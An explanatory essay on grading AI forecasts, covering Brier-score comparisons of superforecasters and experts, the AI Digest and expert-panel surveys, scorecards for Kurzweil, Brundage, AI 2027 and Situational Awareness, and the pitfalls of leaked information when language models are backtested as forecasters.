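| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% therefore has a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1.

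The experts did better on this question, but one question can't show that they are better forecasters. If AI had missed the gold medal, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.0074. The superforecasters scored about 0.12 worse than the experts because the event happened, and would have scored about 0.007 better if it hadn't. If the two groups gave the same pair of forecasts on 18 other questions and none of those events happened, the superforecasters would have the better overall score. A forecast of 2.3% is better for events that happen less than about 5.5% of the time, and 8.6% is better for events that happen more often. A single gold medal isn't enough to tell which kind of event this was. The four AI questions aren't four separate tests either, since the same improvements in language models raised the scores on all of them.

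Across all resolved questions, the superforecasters and experts were nearly equal in accuracy. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Questions about climate technology help explain why the experts did better on AI but not overall. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. On these AI and climate questions, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, so their forecasts were closer to the outcomes for AI but further off for climate.

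Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". These baselines were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and that median may have beaten "no change", but it did not beat "the trend continues".

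Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with the risks they assigned to catastrophes by 2100, so it did not show whose views on long-term dangers to trust, which the organisers had also hoped to learn. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a track record for each type of forecaster, but treats extending such methods to distant questions as an unsolved problem.

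### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest ran a survey with a shorter horizon. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and they weren't typical of the field. According to Epoch AI's analysis, half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, while the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave it an even chance of arriving by 2047.

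| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

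These are good forecasts for a year of fast change. Predicting no change would have missed by 26 points on SWE-bench Verified and by about 40 points or more on Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. The 80% ranges were also reasonable: for respondents who gave them, they contained the true score from 70% of the time on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. On 20 December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 points above it among those who answered afterwards. The 40% forecast combined both groups, so a different mix of early and late answers would have changed it.

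Forecasts of revenue were much worse. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for December 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the true figure gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

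Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reviewed her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and far too low for revenue, which she had put at about $17 billion. People usually accuse forecasters of the opposite mistake, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical use. Cotra felt she had made that mistake in earlier years, but she hadn't recorded clear predictions then, "so it's hard to say".

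Her account of the revenue error shows another limit of recording only a number, because she had to reconstruct the reasoning behind her own forecast. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which was close to $17 billion. Then she concluded that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, in which case the misreading made no difference.

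Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later predicted benchmark scores about equally well, so the survey provides little evidence about who is right over the longer term. One reason is that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what high scores imply. Someone may expect rapid gains on tests and still think machines are decades from doing most jobs.

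### When the test changes

Several results in the AI Digest table needed a judgment call. The RE-Bench question was about seven tasks, but the winning score covered five. Anthropic ran 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks. The 24% that forecasters saw for o3 on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI, whose measurements decided the final result, got at most 18.7% for the same model.

OSWorld scores are even harder to interpret. The benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of them depend on live web pages, so early and late scores aren't fully comparable. Epoch AI first published the final result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

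Epoch AI put the share of flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified at 5 to 10%, but doubted that they explained why scores stopped near 81%, since models had between them solved 87% of the problems. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI later said, in February 2026, that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so the forecasters' overshoot of seven points is weak evidence that they overestimated progress in programming.

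Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that the rating for persuasion would rise, but OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025 and deleted that category, so the question can never be resolved. AI Digest expected in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) that the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would be unresolvable for the same reason, but the organisers eventually resolved it as "yes".

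That decision affects the score. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, both of which happened, and 30% for the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category. Without this last question, the average Brier score is 0.14, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. With it, the average is 0.26.

### The expert panel and the jump of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger project in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the panel can show how individuals' views change, which the AI Impacts surveys could not. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting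 Research Institute, 2026) covers 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then did so again about nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, but three quarters of them moved by no more than one level.

AI benchmark scores soon exceeded the panel's forecasts. In 2025 the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more. In October 2026 Todd, a member of the panel, compared its forecasts with the results and reported that AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His own forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, and he had been more optimistic than most of the panel.

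The AI Digest respondents had come within a point for 2025. Both surveys asked about the 300 base problems in Tiers 1–3 and excluded the 50 harder ones in Tier 4, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. (Epoch AI has since published a page titled *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, so anyone resolving the later forecasts should state which version of the benchmark a score comes from.) Luck explains some of the difference, but the AI Digest respondents also expected faster progress in general, and many of them had just seen o3's score jump.

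Todd's explanation of his error probably applies to others on the panel. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He had also thought of progress as adding points, but at low scores it is closer to multiplying, so going from 2% to 4% is the same kind of advance as going from 10% to 20%. Cotra's forecast supports the idea that newer information and a recent trend helped a lot. In January 2026, when the score stood at about 40%, she extrapolated from an index of many benchmarks and expected roughly 80% by the end of the year, which was too low but much closer than 32%.

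Programming forecasts failed in a similar way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out that the hard set contained 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the 2026 forecast was equivalent to about two. The 2026 forecast was still too low, but only by about three problems.

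The panel came closer on the "80% time horizon", a measure from the evaluation group METR. This is the length of software task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. In April and May 2026, the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd writes that AI had already reached what most people expected for the whole year. That is true of the public's median, but the result was still about twenty minutes below the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

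Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. He chose which forecasts to discuss after seeing the results, which could favour striking misses, but he also included some that held up. Most forecasters had expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he agrees there has been none. Three of his five formal forecasts were within his stated ranges, and the other two were much too low.

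The institute at first misreported the answers to one of the panel's questions, which asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and Murphy and colleagues first described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who is barely confident that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer as someone who is certain of it. Within weeks the institute corrected the description to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The institute can compare the 23% with the panel's vote in 2030, but it can't score that number as the probability experts gave to rapid progress.

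Cotra had similar trouble with some of her own predictions for 2026, even though she had given them probabilities. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. She checked the predictions early, in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Some were easy to resolve. AI systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, which met one of the 80% predictions, and no AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests.

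One of the 20% predictions was that AI would write, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write such a paper. She decided that the prediction had come true "in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she made it. Her 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the prediction counts as true, but 0.04 if it is judged by its wording and AI writes no such paper by the end of the year.

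## Grading predictions that gave no probabilities

Cotra's predictions for 2026 had probabilities and a deadline, but one was still hard to score. Many well-known predictions about AI have no probability and only a rough date, because they come from books, essays and interviews. Anyone grading these forecasters has to reconstruct their track records while already knowing what happened.

### Reconstructing a track record

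The work has six steps, and knowing the outcome can distort each of them.

1. Collect every prediction the person made. People mostly remember the ones that came true or failed badly. According to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, optimistic predictions are also more likely to be published in the first place.
2. Find the original wording and date in an archived copy. A paraphrase written after the event tends to resemble the event.
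3. Restate each prediction as a claim that someone can check. The grader has to decide what "common" or "soon" meant, and the meaning that fits the outcome will seem the natural one.
4. Give each claim a probability, or a grade such as "weakly true". A grader who knows that a claim failed may remember the author as more hesitant, or more certain, than the text supports.
5. Choose the graders. Forecasters know what they meant but want to be right. Outsiders have less at stake, but find it hard to recall how odd a correct prediction once sounded.
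6. Report how many predictions nobody could grade. If 40 out of 100 were right, 40 wrong and 20 too vague, the forecaster was right 50% of the time or 40%, depending on whether the vague ones count. It is also tempting to call a friend's failures vague.

The probability a grader assigns to a word like "likely" can change a score a great deal. Suppose an author called an advance "likely" and it didn't happen. The Brier score is 0.36 if the grader reads "likely" as 60%, and 0.81 if he reads it as 90%. If the advance had happened, the scores would have been 0.16 and 0.01. The choice matters less when the grader applies the same number to many predictions. If the author called ten things likely and seven happened, the average score is 0.22 at 60% and 0.25 at 90%. But a friendly grader who reads the successes as 90% and the failures as 60% gets 0.115, and a hostile one who does the reverse gets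 0.355. Graders can avoid this by choosing a number for each word before they look up any outcomes, although they will already know how the famous predictions turned out.

### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Some kind of date for human-level AI appeared in 95 of them, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. If a predictor had dated only superintelligent AI, or only partial AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. He also had to decide whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. For a prediction made in 1980, the first reading gives 1995 and the second gives 2010.

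Most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns instead of scoring accuracy. Experts' predictions were often fifty years apart, which they took as strong evidence that the experts weren't predicting well. They found little support for the joke that people expect AI just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the author's expected death. They found weak support for the idea that AI is always about twenty years away, as 21 of 62 expert predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

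Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction. The 62 "expert" predictions in the twenty-year test came from the same column, so that result needed redoing too. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 27% of AI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% among researchers working specifically on general AI. Grace could find the error only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

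### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil has graded the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* more than once. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that in one count he rated 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct". In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions in the same book and rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong.

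For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong split the book's predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people made 531 assessments, taking the statements in random order. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, chose which statements to grade and covered all but one. The software engineer Dan Luu later graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which overlaps only partly with the others.

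| Grader | Material | Right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 108-item count | 1999 book | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 147-item count | 1999 book | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 1999 book, 172 statements | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 1999 book, 171 statements | 30% |
| Luu | Wikipedia list | 7% |

Predictions that came true late explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers'. Kurzweil argued that his predictions were for decades, not single years, so those that came true a few years late should count. But only 12 of the 127 predictions he counted as successes needed that allowance, and Armstrong had told the volunteers to accept anything that came true by 2011.

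How a grader interprets the words matters more. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods as pins, and he counted any computer that serves one person as a personal computer. Armstrong told his volunteers to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and to give ambiguous predictions no benefit of the doubt. His example was "Two mighty towers will fall", which seems to describe the attacks of 11 September 2001 only to people who know about them. A prediction counted only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.

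The score also depends on how finely the grader divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives Kurzweil one success out of two. A grader who treats the sentence as one prediction gives him none. If three independent statements each have a 42% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 7%. Luu's figure is also 7%, but he didn't calculate it this way. One reader of Armstrong's work who required every part of a prediction to be right put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20%.

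The two groups of volunteers graded almost the same statements, but their results differed by 12 points. The Youtopia group was not told to ignore neighbouring predictions, which may have affected its grades, or its members may have been stricter. Slightly more than a tenth of the statements were impossible to decide.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. 34 volunteers graded 105 statements and judged about 24% true or weakly true and 65% false or weakly false. They were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they judged false. Armstrong still suspected that most people in 1999 would have done much worse, but there was no comparable set of predictions to check this against.

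### Arb Research and Dan Luu

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports on a wider attempt. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted people who had thought seriously about technology but clearly weren't famous for having been right. He concluded that the three writers had done about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person might at any random thing they tried.

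Gavin Leech, who runs Arb, noticed that he often laughed at a claim from the 1950s and then realised it had come true under another name. This bias is nearly the opposite of the usual worry about hindsight, since the old-fashioned wording made correct predictions look absurd. Readers disputed other verdicts. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and Arb marked this incorrect. He was right by 1961 if he meant that people would reach space, but wrong if he meant that ordinary people would travel there.

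In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), Luu disagreed with Karnofsky and Arb, arguing that futurists' record is bad. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so that he wouldn't be choosing the futurists himself. He graded the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions 3% accurate and the business writer Patrick Dixon's 10%. He found most of Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score, and most of Jacque Fresco's were about a future too distant to judge.

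None of these futurists did well, so Luu added people he remembered as good predictors, and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Caplan mostly took the other side of people's bad bets, so his percentage means little without a baseline. The poor predictors, as Luu describes them, resemble Tetlock's hedgehogs because they applied one big idea to every subject and rarely examined their mistakes.

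Karnofsky and Luu could agree on every individual verdict and still disagree about the record as a whole, because whether a record is "fine" depends on what one expected. A 30% success rate is poor for someone who claimed 86%. It may be impressive for detailed predictions made ten years ahead, but nobody knows how an ordinary reader in 1999 would have done on the same statements.

### Forecasts written to be graded

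The 2016 forecasts of AI policy researcher Miles Brundage were scattered, and most had no stated confidence. He found it "a pain" to collect them, and he noted that scoring them would mean inventing probabilities afterwards, perhaps with other people's help to reduce bias. To make his next forecasts easier to grade, he put them in one blog post in January 2017, each with a percentage.

Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, reports a Brier score of 0.22. He had given a 60% chance to progress on the computer game StarCraft through deep learning, and added that he expected one of the top three programs in an annual competition to use it. The fourth-place program used it. Deep learning had also improved performance on parts of the game, so he could have marked the forecast true, but he treated the competition criterion as a requirement and marked the forecast false.

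Brundage's published calculation also contains a slip. He excluded one forecast because it depended on another that failed, but he still included its penalty in the sum. Without that penalty, the score is 0.21. If the StarCraft forecast counts as true, the score improves to 0.19. An ambiguity in three of his correct forecasts, which concerned scores on Atari games, matters more. An expert he consulted pointed out that the best systems had used far more computing power than earlier ones. If Brundage had required equal computing power, all three forecasts would have failed and his score would have been about 0.30. Stated probabilities fix the fourth step of the reconstruction, but graders still have to interpret the wording of the forecasts.

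Brooks used dates instead of probabilities. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions, each marked "by" a certain year, "no earlier than" a certain year, or not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks explains that he colours a "by 2018" prediction green if the event happened in 2018, and a "no earlier than 2019" prediction green if the event hadn't happened by the end of 2018. He updates the list every year and dates each new comment, as in Brooks (2020), *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, which keeps later explanations separate from the original predictions. But "no earlier than 2030" is equally correct whether the event happens in 2031 or in 2100, and nobody can calculate how confident he was.

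The annual *State of AI Report* also grades its own predictions, which its authors never edit after publication. State of AI Report (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. Counting partial hits this way makes a bigger difference for the 2025 predictions, where 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses give a rate of 20% or 45%. The authors advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits, since they award these themselves. They also say that their misses were more often wrong about timing than about direction, much like the "not yet" defence of Tetlock's experts, but they still count these predictions as misses.

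### Turning AI 2027 into a number

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a story about AI progress that ends with superintelligence. It describes one possible course of events, with many figures and dates but no probability for each. In February 2026 the authors graded the part about 2025 by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. A pace of 1 means events were on schedule, and 0.5 means they were moving half as fast.

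AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The forecasters had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. The AI Digest respondents were also too optimistic about this test. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

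The 65% comes from averaging within categories first and then across them. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and they considered these less informative than predictions about what AI systems can do. This argument is reasonable and lowers their own score, but they made it after seeing the results. The choice matters because they use the pace to adjust their forecasts. An event that the story places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen around December 2027 at 65% of the pace and around May 2027 at 84%.

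One item shows why the exact text of a prediction matters. The forecasters had published a graph of the length of coding tasks AI systems could complete, and it contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the graph, but at 104% when measured against what their model actually implied.

In August 2026 the authors estimated the pace at 70 to 90% and used 75% as their main figure. They had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and changed how they graded others, so the increase from 65% doesn't show that progress had sped up.

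Readers worried that the authors were grading their own work, but the SWE-bench item is some evidence that they weren't lenient. An outside reader who checked the same predictions in October 2025 credited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with about 80%, which relied on running several attempts in parallel. The authors used its ordinary score of 74.5%. They also published every prediction and verdict in a spreadsheet, so anyone can average them differently.

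The verdicts on the story's prose are harder to check. The authors had written that companies would update their models "frequently", and they judged this right because new versions were coming out more often. One reader had taken the word to mean retraining every day or week and would have given the prediction a B or B-minus. Another critic pointed to the authors' estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, arguably the most important part of the story, which had risen at only 17% of the predicted pace. The authors replied that they had since lowered their estimate of what the speed-up was in April 2025, and that most of the shortfall came from having set this starting point too high.

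A more technical objection is that a story made of the most likely next steps will usually run too fast. Suppose each of a project's three stages has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking twelve. The most likely sequence is three fast stages, which take 18 months, but it has only a 22% chance of happening. The median is 24 months. Even a forecaster whose beliefs were exactly right would therefore typically see events move at 75% of the pace of her most likely story. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, replied that the story's timeline was close to the single most likely year for most of them, and that they had also chosen steps that fit together plausibly. They had always said the story was faster than their median. His own median date for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030, three years later than in the story. Slower progress than in the story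 is therefore weak evidence that the authors' actual forecasts were too early.

### Scorecards for Situational Awareness

Several outsiders have graded Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. A year later, Nathan Delisle checked its figures for growth in computing power and algorithms and found the overall pace roughly supported. In March 2026, Jamie Harris reviewed a wider range of claims and noted, for example, that even the most generous estimate of AI revenue was about $60 billion a year, compared with about $100 billion in the essay. Two years after publication, a third reviewer sorted eight major predictions into three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge.

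The grader marked as "wrong" the claim that openly available models would fade while secret methods gave the United States a lasting lead. He put Chinese open models only three to six months behind the best. The essay was right if it meant only that the very best models would stay private. He chose the broader meaning because Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs depends on it, and said he was grading what a careful reader in 2024 would have understood. A commenter thought the prediction was a miss but not a clear one. The grader had also said in advance that he would reopen the question if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models, which makes the verdict itself a kind of recorded forecast. He acknowledged that any such scorecard favours concrete claims, so the essay's strategic arguments, which may matter more, get less scrutiny.

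### Language models as judges of foreseeability

None of these methods can show whether an advance was foreseeable if nobody recorded a forecast. Researchers could instead try backtesting, which means giving a language model only what people knew on a past date and asking how likely the advance was. This works only if the model has no information about the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways such information can reach the model.

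The most obvious way for a model to have information about an outcome is through its training data. Developers give a cutoff date for that data, but they don't guarantee that it contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly answered that they had met on 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit, but a person grading the answers couldn't tell whether it was.

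Search engines can also reveal later events. A search limited to the months before October 2024 returned a page that mentioned that month's Nobel Peace Prize. Even correctly dated pages can reveal the answer, because today's search engine determines which old pages rank highly. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

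A question can reveal its own outcome. For example, researchers in 2025 might backtest a model on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. Questions written from later news reports are worse, because nobody would have thought to ask many of them beforehand. A list of past AI breakthroughs has the same problem, because it leaves out the advances that people expected but that never came.

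Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could already be checked, and treating a model's release date as the safe cutoff for its knowledge. But a model released before an advance may be a much weaker forecaster than a current one. If it gives the advance a 5% chance, the advance may have been hard to foresee, or the model may have been bad at forecasting. To tell which, a grader needs the model's track record on many other questions from the same period.
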